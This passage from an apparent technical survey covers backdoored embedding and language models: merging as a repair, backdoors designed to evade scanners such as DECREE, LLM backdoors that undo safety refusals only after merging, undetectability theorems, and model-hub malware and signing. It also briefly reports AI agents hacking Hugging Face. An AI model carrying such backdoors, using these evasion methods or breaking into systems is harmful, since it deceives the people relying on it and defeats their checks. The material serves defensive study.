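| News topics (AG News) | 91.0% | 51.1% | 40.8% | 57.7% | 19.2% | 2.8% | 2.1% |
| Does a passage answer a question? (QNLI) | 98.9% | 39.2% | 35.5% | 88.5% | 3.2% | 26.5% | 15.4% |

Averaging changed ordinary accuracy by at most one percentage point. The averaged model gave the attacker's label to 50.5% of triggered offensive posts, only 8.1 points more than a clean model did (42.4%). The largest gap from the clean model was 11 points, on QNLI. DAN did better on two tasks, but it requires knowing exactly how many of the inputs are poisoned.

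The results were similar on RoBERTa-large, Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B. More elaborate merging methods made little difference. On film reviews, average attack success was 23.5% with Fisher merging, which gives more weight to important parameters, and 22.8% with TIES, which drops small changes and resolves sign conflicts.

The choice of partner mattered much more. Some partners were clean models trained on other review collections. The rare-word backdoor still worked 99.5% of the time after averaging with a model trained on IMDB, and 78.0% of the time with one trained on Amazon reviews. Averaging with three models (IMDB, Amazon and Yelp) lowered the success rate to 13.1%.

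Training length also mattered. A backdoored model trained for nine epochs kept an attack success rate of 67.3% when averaged with a clean model trained for three. Longer training probably produces a larger task vector, which has the same effect as giving the backdoored model a larger share of the average.

### Training a partner for the merge

A defender who can't find suitable checkpoints to merge with can train one. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models*, fine-tune the original base model on about a tenth of the clean training data and merge the result with the suspect model. In an emotion classification test, this reduced attack success from 72% to 8% and accuracy from 93% to 92%.

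The method also worked on a backdoor that resisted fine-tuning. On GPT-J, LLaMA and LLaMA-2, merging alone reduced the CBA attack's success rate from about 99–100% to between 8% and 13%, while ordinary fine-tuning left it between 80% and 100%. This is encouraging for retrievers, because clean fine-tuning also failed on Xu and colleagues' backdoored E5 model.

But merging with a clean model doesn't always remove the backdoor. Chen, Sun and colleagues also merged a model fine-tuned on the full clean data with another fine-tuned on backdoor data, and the merged model still had an attack success rate of 83% and an accuracy of 92%. They point out that merged models usually keep the abilities of both original models. If the second model had learned little except the backdoor, most of its task vector would have encoded the backdoor, and half of that vector could still have been enough to keep it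 working.

In another experiment, they swapped the roles of the clean and backdoor examples. The backdoor's success rate in the merged model then stayed at 100%, while accuracy on clean inputs fell to 0%. Averaging evidently doesn't favour good behaviour over bad. Which behaviour survives depends on what each parent model learned and how strongly.

Attackers who know about the method can try to cancel the partner checkpoint's contribution in advance. When Chen, Sun and colleagues simulated this, their full defence, which also adds contradictory evidence to the prompt, still reduced attack success to between 9% and 15%. A retriever has no equivalent of the added evidence.

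### Backdoors that survive clean partners

Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, isolate the backdoor's part of a task vector by subtracting a clean fine-tuned model from a backdoored one trained for the same task:

$$\mathrm{BV}=\theta_{\text{backdoored}}-\theta_{\text{clean}}$$

They then added this vector to a clean CLIP image classifier at increasing strength. Attack success rose sharply, while ordinary accuracy stayed about the same. This supports the idea of dilution, since adding the vector at lower strength gives a weaker backdoor.

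Pawlak and colleagues removed BadNets, the standard fixed-patch attack, by averaging one backdoored model with nine clean ones, which cut the attack's success rate to about 0.2% of images. BadMerging, a 2024 attack designed to survive merging, still succeeded on 27% of images from CIFAR-100 and 84% from a 100-class subset of ImageNet, even though the backdoored model made up only 10% of the average.

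The triggers explain the difference. BadNets trains the model to respond to an arbitrary pattern, which the other nine models have not learned. BadMerging's trigger exploits a weakness of the base model that every model fine-tuned from it inherits. This trigger had some effect even on merges of only clean models.

In the linear example, this amounts to shrinking the margin by which the planted document trails in the clean models. If that margin were 0.02 instead of 0.20, the backdoored model would need a share of only 6.25%, and the document would still rank first in an average of 15 models.

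Pawlak and colleagues also built reinforced versions of both attacks. When the backdoored model was merged with nine clean models, reinforced BadMerging succeeded on 97% of CIFAR-100 images and nearly 100% of ImageNet images. The success rate of BadNets rose to 12% on CIFAR-100 and 29% on ImageNet.

A defender can subtract a backdoor during the merge instead of relying on averaging to dilute it. The defender trains a backdoor with a simple trigger, such as a white square, computes its vector and subtracts that vector when merging. This relies on different backdoors having similar vectors. Vectors from separate BadMerging attacks had cosine similarities of 0.60 to 0.72, compared with 0.54 to 0.56 for ordinary task vectors.

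| Attack success after merging with nine clean models | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| BadMerging, no subtraction | 27.3% | 84.0% |
| BadMerging, white-square vector subtracted | 20.7% | 66.8% |
| BadMerging, BadNets vector subtracted | 16.6% | 65.3% |
| Reinforced BadMerging, no subtraction | 97.2% | 100.0% |
| Reinforced BadMerging, BadNets vector subtracted | 89.2% | 99.9% |

Subtraction lowered accuracy by less than half a point but left most of each backdoor in place. Like the planted-trigger repairs, it depends on the attacker's backdoor resembling one the defender made.

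### Merging models trained for different tasks

Most of these tests merged models trained for the same task. *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) instead merged six CLIP models, two of which were backdoored, each trained for a different image classification task.

Defense-Aware Merging (DAM) creates one image perturbation per task to stand in for the unknown trigger. It then learns two masks over the task vectors. One marks weights where the tasks interfere with each other, and the other marks weights sensitive to the perturbations. DAM resets the marked weights to their base values.

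| Method | Accuracy, all six tasks | Attack success, two backdoored tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Six separate models, two backdoored | 89.4% | 99.2% |
| Plain averaging | 71.5% | 93.1% |
| Fisher merging | 76.3% | 59.6% |
| Concrete, the most accurate merging method | 85.9% | 70.8% |
| DAM | 85.2% | 64.5% |
| Six separate clean models | 91.2% | 33.2% |

Plain averaging lowered accuracy by 18 points and hardly weakened the backdoors, even though each backdoored model made up only a sixth of the average. This is probably because the other five models had never learned the right answers for the backdoored task, so their weights did little to counteract the trigger. On satellite photographs, one of the two backdoored tasks, the attack still succeeded every time.

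The trigger also worked on 36% of images with the clean house-number model, but on 73% after averaging. Merging a suspect checkpoint into a clean one can therefore make the clean one more vulnerable to the trigger.

DAM is an improvement, but it does not repair the backdoor, which still works 64.5% of the time. When the merge also included a clean model for each backdoored task, attack success was 24.5%, closer to the level of clean models, compared with 29.5% for the averaging method of Arora and colleagues. Adding BadMerging to the attack on DAM raised average success over the six tasks by less than a percentage point, so DAM may resist it better than plain averaging does. DAM tunes its masks by making the merged model's class predictions more confident, so a retriever would need a replacement for those predictions.

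### A backdoor that appears only after merging

Some attacks plant a backdoor that merging activates. In *Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Un-Alignment Against Large Language Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built language models that refused every harmful request in their tests, with or without the trigger. After these models were merged with ordinary models from the same base, the trigger made the merged models comply with 86% to 96% of those requests.

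Those merges used task arithmetic and similar methods. Plain averaging gave a different picture:

| Models averaged | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 91.7% | 87.5% | 16.7% | 4.2% | 0% | 0% |

The collapse between three and four models is much steeper than a proportional decline. It also means that a defender who averaged a suspect with one or two partners would have created a working backdoor where there had been a dormant one. When Chen, Chen and colleagues added the task vectors at full strength instead, attack success stayed between 93% and 96% with anything from two to seven models. (With seven, the merged model also complied with 92.5% of harmful requests that had no trigger, so by then the trigger made little difference.)

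A scan before merging would have missed this backdoor. BEAT, a detector for this type of backdoor, had an AUROC of 50% to 57% on the three dormant models and 94% to 100% after merging. The merged model therefore needs its own scan, even if every checkpoint in it has passed one.

Other repairs had mixed results. In one of the models, removing the smallest 10% of the weights before merging prevented the backdoor from appearing. But fine-tuning the same model on 200 examples of safe behaviour activated the backdoor before any merge, raising its success rate from 0% to 96%.

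### What a merge of retrievers would need

None of these experiments repaired a retriever. The CLIP models come closest, but the researchers tested them as classifiers.

The averaged models must have the same architecture and should also have the same starting weights. For example, two retrievers whose vectors are exact opposites return identical rankings, but averaging their final layers gives zero for every input. Models fine-tuned from one base are much less likely to differ in this way. The hundreds of bge-m3 variants are therefore candidates for averaging with each other, but not with a variant of E5.

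The checkpoints also have to combine token vectors into a text vector in the same way, either by taking one token's vector or by averaging them all. Some encoders also need a prefix such as "query:" before each query, and this has to match too. If the checkpoints follow different conventions, no setting is correct for the merged model, and a poor score might reflect the mismatch instead of a failed repair. If queries and documents have separate encoders, the defender should average the query encoders separately from the document encoders.

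The models being averaged should not descend from a model that carries the backdoor, because each of them could bring it into the merge. Adding checkpoints trained on the same poisoned dataset is just as unhelpful.

Developers already merge checkpoints of embedding models, but this offers little protection against backdoors. Google merged checkpoints trained on different data mixtures to make EmbeddingGemma, and Alibaba merged checkpoints to make Qwen3 Embedding, both to improve quality. When all the checkpoints come from one team, a backdoor from a poisoned source used in every training run would survive the averaging.

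The defender also has to build a new index. Merging only the query encoder would avoid this, but there is no training step to realign the merged query vectors with the old index.

The biggest drawback of averaging may be the loss of whatever made the suspect model worth downloading. Averaging dilutes everything that only one model has learned, whether a backdoor or knowledge of contract law. Suppose a legal retriever finds the right case for 80% of queries and its base model for 68%. If quality changed in proportion to the weights, averaging the retriever equally with two general-purpose models no better than the base would leave 72%. Arora and colleagues' classifiers avoided this loss because all the averaged models had learned the same task.

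Training the partner checkpoint on the defender's own clean pairs is the most promising version for a retriever. A defender could test this directly in Xu and colleagues' setting by fine-tuning e5-base-v2, the base model of the backdoored retriever, on clean pairs and averaging the result with the suspect in several proportions. They could then measure both ordinary search quality and the effect of adding "author" to a question. The test should include backdoors that are inactive before the merge, to cover the kind of failure that Chen, Chen and colleagues found.

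## Backdoors built to pass scans and survive repair

An adaptive backdoor is built with knowledge of the defence it will face. One example is a backdoor that stays dormant until someone merges the model, and attackers can plan for scanners in the same way. Most scanners and outlier tests for encoders assume that triggered inputs have nearly the same embedding, that these embeddings lie apart from clean ones, or that the trigger is small. Defenders may also assume that a model is clean because it passed a purification test. Researchers have built backdoors that break each of these assumptions, some with very little effort.

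### Triggered inputs that don't gather tightly

Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on encoders trained to keep the embeddings of triggered images apart. In their main example, the encoder scored 0.14 and so passed the threshold of 0.1, but the attack success rate fell from 99.9% to 69.9%. They also varied the effort spent on evasion, with ten encoders at each level:

| Effort to evade | DECREE score (flags below 0.1) | Attack success | Accuracy on clean images |
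|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.056 | 99.7% | 76.2% |
| Low | 0.084 | 93.6% | 73.0% |
| Medium | 0.140 | 69.9% | 72.5% |
| High | 0.276 | 31.0% | 72.1% |

They conclude that an attacker can hardly evade DECREE and keep a high success rate. However, a straight line between the table's second and third rows crosses the 0.1 threshold at a success rate of about 87%, so an attacker who aimed just past it might have lost much less than 30 points.

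*Distribution Preserving Backdoor Attack in Self-supervised Learning* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces DRUPE, which shows that the trade-off doesn't hold for every attack. Five of the paper's six authors had also worked on DECREE. The embeddings of DRUPE's triggered images spread over the region that the target class normally occupies and mix with those of clean images. The table compares DRUPE with three other attacks on encoders trained on CIFAR-10. The Beatrix detector looks for unusual patterns among the values in an image's embedding.

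| Attack | Attack success | Mean similarity of triggered images | Distance from clean images | Encoders flagged by DECREE | Triggered images flagged by Beatrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 99.3% | 0.99 | 12.95 | 10 of 10 | 98.7% |
| WB | 98.6% | 0.97 | 1.98 | 10 of 10 | 12.1% |
| AdvEmbed | 94.9% | 0.98 | 2.67 | 10 of 10 | 0.0% |
| DRUPE | 97.2% | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0 of 10 | 8.0% |

The distance compares the two sets of embeddings as a whole, relative to the spread of the clean ones. Beatrix also flagged about 5% of clean images in every test, so its 8.0% on DRUPE is hardly better than guessing.

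Across nine combinations of datasets, DRUPE's success rate averaged 97.7%, compared with 99.0% for BadEncoder, and its accuracy was 0.8 points lower. The gap in success rate was larger on CLIP, which picks the nearest caption much as a retriever picks the nearest document. DRUPE succeeded on 91.4% of images and BadEncoder on 99.5%. DECREE failed to detect DRUPE on CLIP too. Tao and colleagues did not test DRUPE on text encoders.

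A defender who knows how DRUPE works can restore some of DECREE's ability to detect its backdoors. The triggered embeddings still form a few loose groups, and when at least 80% of the images in a scan came from one group, DECREE detected 9 of 10 backdoored encoders. It detected 2 at 60% and none at 40%. But the defender doesn't know which images belong to the same group, and clustering the clean images into the right number of groups was only 60% accurate.

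Tao and colleagues put the chance that 15 random images all belong to one of three groups at about 2 in 10 million. That seems too pessimistic if only 80% of the images need to share a group, because at least 12 of the 15 do so about once in 1,200 draws. At 15 to 20 seconds per scan, 1,200 scans would take five to seven hours. Running so many searches on such small sets would also produce false alarms, and nobody seems to have tried this approach.

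DRUPE has room to spread because a classifier gives the same label anywhere in the target region. A retriever backdoor that promotes a single document has less. If all vectors have length 1 and each triggered query $q_i$ has a cosine of at least $c>0$ with the planted document $d$, then

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}q_i\cdot q_j=\Big\lVert\frac1N\sum_i q_i\Big\rVert^2\ \ge\ \Big(\frac1N\sum_i q_i\cdot d\Big)^2\ \ge\ c^2$$

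Suppose the best genuine document for each query scores 0.8. The planted document must score higher to rank first, so the triggered queries have a mean similarity to one another of at least 0.64, however the attacker trains the model. A search that requires a similarity of 0.99, as DECREE does, could miss this backdoor. A lower threshold might catch it if clean queries are much less alike, but the defender would need clean retrievers to set that threshold. An untargeted backdoor has no such minimum similarity.

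### Triggered inputs that lie among clean ones

The WB and AdvEmbed rows show that the first two assumptions can fail separately. Both attacks move triggered images close enough to clean ones to defeat Beatrix, but the triggered images remain so similar to one another that DECREE detects every encoder they backdoor. To evade both kinds of test, an attacker must also make the triggered images less alike, as DRUPE does.

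When the representations of triggered inputs lie among those of clean inputs, most outlier tests stop working, including spectral signatures and activation clustering. WB still averaged 95.4% attack success over the nine dataset combinations, and its accuracy was only about a point lower than BadEncoder's.

Checks that compare an image with its own embedding don't depend on where the other embeddings lie. The decoder from Hou and colleagues caught most of DRUPE's triggered images in the BackdoorIDS tests, but with many false alarms. Retraining also weakened DRUPE, though this doesn't help a team that uses a retriever as downloaded. When Tao and colleagues trained the encoder together with a downstream classifier, attack success fell from 96.7% to 48.6% and accuracy rose slightly.

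Scanning a classifier built on the encoder gives a weaker signal. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) reports five runs on each of five traffic-sign classifiers built on DRUPE encoders. An existing detector, MMBD, found the backdoor in 4% of runs, and the paper's improved version of it found the backdoor in 60%. Those figures cover only backdoored models, and both detectors work only on models that have classes.

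### Triggers that are not small

DECREE's threshold of 0.1 is based on the argument that a large trigger would be too conspicuous, but a faint change to the whole image covers a large area and is still hard to see. Feng and colleagues found that two such triggers worked on only about 10% of images, and Tao and colleagues cite that result as a reason to study patches. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (2025) shows that such triggers can work. Its attack averaged 99.1% success in tests across five datasets and six training methods, and it evaded DECREE.

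A trigger that faintly changes the whole image no longer lowers the attacker's success rate much. The attacker has to edit the image file to add it, whereas a patch can be a sticker on a real object. A defender can search for a faint overall change instead of a patch, as CLIP-Inspector does, or train the encoder to ignore both kinds of trigger, as GARD does.

The corresponding assumption for text is that the trigger is a short, fixed string, which is false when the trigger is a grammatical error or a writing style. A defender who thinks to try the right kind of rewrite could still detect the backdoor by applying it to a group of queries and comparing the suspect model's results with those of a trusted reference model.

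### A purification test that proves little

Xu and colleagues found that weak purification can hide a retriever's backdoor from detectors without removing it. The table gives the average distance of each detector's AUROC from 50%, in percentage points, on the MuSiQue questions.

| Detector | Untargeted, before | Untargeted, after | One document, before | One document, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
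| Spectral signatures | 46.5 | 29.3 | 40.4 | 26.2 |
| Top-K instability | 44.6 | 14.7 | 34.0 | 29.3 |
| Activation clustering | 41.2 | 23.8 | 35.3 | 30.6 |
| "PICCOLO" inversion | 40.0 | 21.6 | 26.7 | 11.0 |
| "Neural Cleanse" inversion | 38.2 | 19.4 | 25.0 | 12.0 |
| STRIP version | 20.6 | 16.1 | 22.3 | 20.1 |
| RAP version | 11.4 | 10.9 | 6.3 | 8.1 |

The untargeted backdoor did as much harm as before, with F1 on triggered questions changing by at most 0.9 points. An uninformative detector could reach a distance of 25 points if all the "author" questions moved together. Only spectral signatures stayed above that distance on this backdoor.

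The backdoor aimed at one document was harder to hide from clustering, as the clustering distance stayed above 30 at every level of concealment. But the signal had become hard to use, because triggered questions scored high in some runs and low in others, about equally often, giving clustering a mean AUROC of 46.5%.

The top-K test remained more reliable because its direction never changed. Questions containing "author" still had unusually stable results, and the test's AUROC was 20.7%, or 79.3% once the defender reverses the scores, which is good enough to choose questions for a person to review.

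Concealing this second backdoor reduced its harm to answers, with F1 on triggered questions rising from 26.3 to 33.7 on HotpotQA and from 46.6 to 50.6 on TriviaQA. The Pavia Cathedral page still reached the top three in every round for at least 99.8% of triggered questions. An additional concealment step lowered the clustering and spectral signals further, and it also reduced the harm further in the one version that Xu and colleagues tested on answers.

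No version was best at evading every detector. In a more heavily processed copy of the untargeted model, the clustering distance fell to 18.2, but the "PICCOLO" distance rose to 42.3, above its value before concealment. A defender has a better chance of finding a backdoor by running several unrelated tests than by relying on the strongest one.

A publisher's statement that a checkpoint has been purified is therefore weak evidence, even if the publisher can show that a planted trigger no longer works. The defender has to test what the retriever does, for example by comparing the documents it returns with those from a trusted retriever. This comparison doesn't depend on how the embeddings cluster.

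### What the undetectability theorems prove

These attacks evade particular tests, whereas Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, ask whether a backdoor can evade every efficient test. They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can tell whether a classifier came from an honest training algorithm or from one that also plants the backdoor. A test is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem.

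Their broadest theorem assumes that the tester can submit inputs and see outputs but can't see the weights. An attacker can then backdoor any classifier so that no efficient tester can find even one input on which it differs from the original. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, as most cryptography does. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The trigger is a digital signature that nobody can forge without a secret key.

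A defender who downloads a checkpoint has the weights, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) points out that the part of the network that checks the signature is easy to find in them. The signature check may also be slow. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) reports a working backdoor of this kind for image classification and names heavy computation as its main drawback.

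The proof covers far fewer models when the tester can see the weights and training data. It applies to two types of network, both with one hidden layer of random weights, where training adjusts only the output layer. For one type, the proof assumes that certain lattice problems are hard, as does much post-quantum cryptography. For the other, it assumes that a sparse pattern hidden in random data is hard to find. Under those assumptions, no efficient test, including spectral signatures, can detect the backdoor in these networks.

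This second theorem doesn't cover retrievers. A retriever has many layers, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the proof needs weights drawn from a known random distribution, which a pre-trained model doesn't have. The first theorem is about classifiers, but its method would probably also work for a model that outputs a vector. Ordinary questions set off a backdoor triggered by the word "author", and anyone with a clean retriever could find the difference, so an attacker who wants the theorem's protection has to choose a trigger that nobody types by accident.

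*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) gives the closest result for embedding models. The model $M$ outputs a vector, and the attacker holds a secret $z$ such that, for every input $x$, $x+z$ is quite different from $x$ but $M(x+z)$ is unusually close to $M(x)$. If the first layer compresses $n$ numbers into $m$, even a tester with unlimited computing power can detect the backdoor with an advantage of at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$ over guessing. For a compression from 10,000 to 100, that is 10%, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

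The theorem requires a random first layer that stays frozen during training, later layers that neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, and inputs that are bounded whole numbers. A text encoder that learns its word embeddings doesn't meet the first condition. Bogdanov and colleagues also report a weakness that Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to them in the 2022 lattice construction. Someone without the key can efficiently produce adversarial inputs at least as strong as those the backdoor provides. Bogdanov and colleagues describe two newer constructions for modern image classifiers, but neither offers a guarantee against testers with unlimited computing power.

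Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also prove in the 2022 paper that an attacker can rewrite any network so that gradient descent never changes it, while keeping its outputs identical and its size similar. Clean fine-tuning would then have no effect. A defender could notice this, since fine-tuning that leaves every weight unchanged is suspicious. Whether the paper's backdoors for random-feature networks can survive fine-tuning remains open.

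### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor that no test can detect. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to hand-washing, which removes germs that nobody can see. Their method builds on an old technique for correcting faulty programs.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts modulo 100 but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute 20 + 30, the defender picks a random number, such as 47, and has the program compute 20 + 47 = 67, 30 − 47 = 83, and then 67 + 83 = 50. All three answers are correct about 61% of the time, so repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. An attacker who corrupted the answer to 20 + 30 gains nothing, because the defender almost never asks the program to compute 20 + 30 directly.

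Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove similar results for learned models. Their methods use only the model's outputs and, in some cases, correctly labelled examples. They assume nothing about the suspect model's internals, but they need the true labels to follow a simple rule. One method rebuilds the whole model when the labels are close to a function with a few dominant components, such as a shallow decision tree. Others correct one prediction at a time when the labels are close to a linear or polynomial function.

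Search doesn't fit any of these cases. Nobody has shown how to replace a question with several random questions whose vectors can be combined to give the correct vector for the original. Averaging over slightly altered inputs is easier to apply, and the 2022 paper proves that it stops triggers smaller than the alterations if the correct output changes smoothly with the input. But changing one word in a query can change what it should retrieve. An attacker who controls the model can also corrupt its outputs for every input near the chosen one, as the 2024 paper points out, and then the average is wrong too.

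### What a fair adaptive test would report

Feng and colleagues tried one way of evading DECREE and concluded that evasion had serious drawbacks for the attacker, but a year later DRUPE evaded it with few. A fair evaluation of a retriever defence should give the attacker full knowledge of the defence, try several very different attacks and report how much effort went into each. It should cover untargeted backdoors and triggers made of ordinary words, phrases or grammatical errors, and it should place triggers in documents as well as queries.

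For each approach, the evaluation should report the detector's score, ordinary search quality, and ASR@k, with k set to the number of passages the language model reads. It should report these at several levels of evasion, as Feng and colleagues did. It should also measure answer quality separately. Xu and colleagues' concealed one-document backdoor did less harm to answers, but the planted page appeared just as reliably, so reporting only one of these measures would be misleading.

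Detection rates mean little without the false alarm rates on clean retrievers, including ones fine-tuned for other subjects. Evaluators should set the threshold on one group of clean models and test it on another. Xu and colleagues set their supplementary threshold using the clean questions in the test set, so results at that threshold can't show how many false alarms to expect on new questions.

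Testing a detector on only a few models also leaves its error rates uncertain. DECREE caught none of ten DRUPE encoders, which at the usual 95% level is consistent with a true detection rate as high as 26%. Likewise, if a detector raises no false alarms on ten clean encoders, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 26%. The test models should come from separate training runs, because running a detector 200 times on one checkpoint doesn't measure how well it works on others.

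Evaluators should choose the attacker's best version of a backdoor on one dataset and report its results on another, as Xu and colleagues did for the untargeted backdoor. Concealment cut the spectral distance from 44.3 to 16.1 on the TriviaQA questions used to choose the version, but the distance was still 29.3 on new questions from MuSiQue. Testing on TriviaQA alone would have made the concealment look much more complete.

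If a defence includes a repair, its developers should not use the real trigger to decide when to stop training. They should test whether that trigger still works only after training has stopped. They should also scan the model again after fine-tuning or merging, since either can activate a dormant backdoor. When a defence combines several tests, the report should give the false-alarm rate of the whole combination, because each added test could wrongly flag a clean retriever.

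## Deciding whether to deploy, repair or replace a checkpoint

A defender with a downloaded retriever can deploy it, repair it or replace it. Running the quick checks first makes sense because some can rule out a checkpoint before anyone spends time scanning it or encoding a corpus.

| Step | Result that would change the decision |
|---|---|
| 1. Check the publisher and the files | Malicious code or a failed signature: discard the checkpoint |
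| 2. Find a trusted base model | The base searches nearly as well: deploy the base |
| 3. Run the scans that the available access allows | A recovered trigger changes the results of ordinary queries: replace or repair |
| 4. Repair, if there is a reason to keep the checkpoint | Training from the base would give equal quality: skip the repair |
| 5. Re-encode a sample of the corpus, then all of it | Search quality on the sample falls to the base model's level: replace |
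| 6. Test again | The trigger still works, or a new scan finds another: replace |

### Scanning files for malicious code

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes tampering with a model's code from poisoning its weights. Malware scanners look for malicious code, which can run as soon as someone loads the model. They can't detect a learned backdoor, because it consists only of ordinary-looking numbers in the weights.

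The scans on public hubs are of the first kind. Hugging Face scans every file each time a repository changes, according to its *Malware Scanning* documentation. It also lists the code that a pickle file imports, according to its *Pickle Scanning* page. Pickle is a common format for saved weights that can run code when it loads. Scanners from two security companies, JFrog and Protect AI, also check for malicious code, but a clean result from all these scans is no evidence about whether a model has triggers.

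These scanners can also miss malicious code. As heise online reported in *Hugging Face*, ReversingLabs found two models on the hub that opened a remote connection to an attacker, and the hub's scanners had flagged neither. The pickle scanner may have missed them because their files used 7z compression instead of the usual ZIP.

The safetensors format avoids the pickle problem for weights, but other files in a repository can also be dangerous. Underhill (2026), in *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution*, describes a flaw in Transformers, a library many people use to load encoders. A single field in a configuration file could make the library download and run an attacker's code, even with remote code switched off. The flaw affected installations with the optional kernels package, and a patch now exists. A defender should still load an unfamiliar checkpoint for the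 first time on an isolated machine that holds no passwords or keys.

Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones. That count covers hidden malware and doctored chat templates, so it can't be used to estimate how many checkpoints have learned backdoors. The main campaign planted a Windows trojan in the model files and only later changed the template to make the model print the command for unpacking it. Because a repository can change after a check, the result applies only to the version checked.

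NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, joint guidance from security agencies in eight countries, recommends keeping a registry of approved model versions and testing each new version before use.

### What a signature proves

A digital signature shows who released a set of files and whether anyone has changed them since. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard for signing models. The publisher lists every file with its cryptographic hash, then signs the list with a private key. Anyone with the public key can check the signature and recompute the hashes. Changing the weights, the tokenizer or the configuration makes the check fail.

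NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment on Google's Kaggle hub that automatically signed models at upload with the uploader's account identity, so users could tell whether a model came from Meta or an impostor. Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026) reports that since June 2026, publishers on the site have been able to release models from an automated build system without storing an access token that attackers could steal.

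A signature also guards against a compromised hub. Stokel-Walker (2026) mentions in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that AI agents hacked Hugging Face earlier that year.

Signing does not protect against a dishonest publisher, who can sign a backdoored model as easily as a clean one. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry coalition on AI security, distinguishes claims about integrity (these are the files that A released), provenance (A made them by this process from these inputs) and properties (A measured this benchmark score). Provenance claims would help most with a retriever, because they could name the base model and the training data. OpenSSF's signing tool handles integrity today, and its developers plan to add signed provenance. Even with signed provenance, the defender would have to trust whoever made the claim.

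A signature that fails verification is a reason to discard the download. A valid signature from an unknown publisher should have little effect on the decision, and so should a missing signature on a hub that doesn't require one.

### Finding a base and choosing the scans

In May 2026, Hugging Face added a filter that hides fine-tuned, merged and quantized models, which makes original base models easier to find. If the publisher of a suspect checkpoint names a base model, comparing the two models' weights can test the claim. If the weights look unrelated, that is a reason to treat the checkpoint's origin as unknown.

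The defender should then run the base model on their own queries. If it does nearly as well as the suspect, the defender has no reason to accept the suspect's extra risk. Even if it does much worse, it can serve as the reference for scans and as the starting point for a replacement.

The scans a defender can run depend on what they have besides the weights, such as a trusted base model or a corpus. Microsoft's scanner won't work on an embedding model because the scanner begins by getting a language model to reproduce memorised pieces of its poisoned training data, and an embedding model doesn't generate text.

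### What a scan verdict is worth

Suppose that 1 in 100 checkpoints has a backdoor and that a scanner is right 92.8% of the time on both clean and backdoored ones, which was LMSanitator's overall accuracy on text encoders. In 10,000 checkpoints, the expected numbers are:

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 backdoored checkpoints | 93 | 7 |
| 9,900 clean checkpoints | 713 | 9,187 |
| Chance that such a checkpoint has a backdoor | 11.5% | 0.08% |

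If 1 in 100 checkpoints is backdoored, a flag raises the chance of a backdoor more than elevenfold, but nearly nine out of ten flagged checkpoints are clean. The result depends heavily on that 1 in 100 figure, which is an assumption because nobody appears to have measured how common backdoored retrievers are. If the rate were 1 in 1,000, a flagged checkpoint would have a 1.3% chance of being backdoored, and if it were 1 in 10, the chance would be 59%.

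The 0.08% figure also holds only if the scanner catches 92.8% of the backdoors actually present. LMSanitator achieved that rate on backdoors that give different triggered sentences nearly the same output. Suppose half of the 100 backdoored checkpoints instead scatter the outputs for triggered queries, and the scanner flags those checkpoints only as often as it flags clean models. About 50 of the 100 would then pass, and the chance of a backdoor after a pass would be 0.54%, seven times as high. If every backdoor were of the scattering kind, the chance after a pass would be 1%, the same as before the scan. No efficient scanner could detect every kind of backdoor if sparse PCA, a statistical problem, is as hard to solve as *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* assumes.

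Whether a verdict should change the decision depends on the stakes. If a backdoor has probability $p$ and would cause harm $H$, replacing the checkpoint at a cost of $R$ is worthwhile when

$$pH>R,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \frac{H}{R}>\frac1p$$

This treats the replacement as clean and just as good, which flatters it somewhat.

| | Harm must exceed the cost of replacement by a factor of |
|---|---|
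| Before any scan | 100 |
| After a flag | 9 |
| After a pass | 1,280 |
| After a flag, if half of backdoors are invisible to the scanner | 15 |
| After a pass, if half of backdoors are invisible to the scanner | 185 |

For a hobby project where the factor is 5, the scan doesn't affect the decision, because the developer should keep the checkpoint even if the scanner flags it. For a medical search tool where the factor is 500, a pass would justify deployment if the scanner could detect every kind of backdoor. If it can detect only half of them, the tool's owner should replace the checkpoint whatever the result.

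Between those extremes, a flag is a reason to investigate. If a second scanner with the same accuracy and independent errors also raised a flag, the chance of a backdoor would rise to 63%. Two scanners that both check whether triggered inputs have similar embeddings will tend to make the same mistakes, so the second should use a different method. If a scan returns an actual word or phrase, the defender should add it to a few hundred ordinary queries and compare the results with the base model's. Seeing the same unrelated page rise to the top for all of them would confirm a backdoor faster than another scan.

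### Repairing costs about as much as retraining

Repairing a checkpoint by fine-tuning and training a replacement from a trusted base both need clean query-document pairs and a new index.

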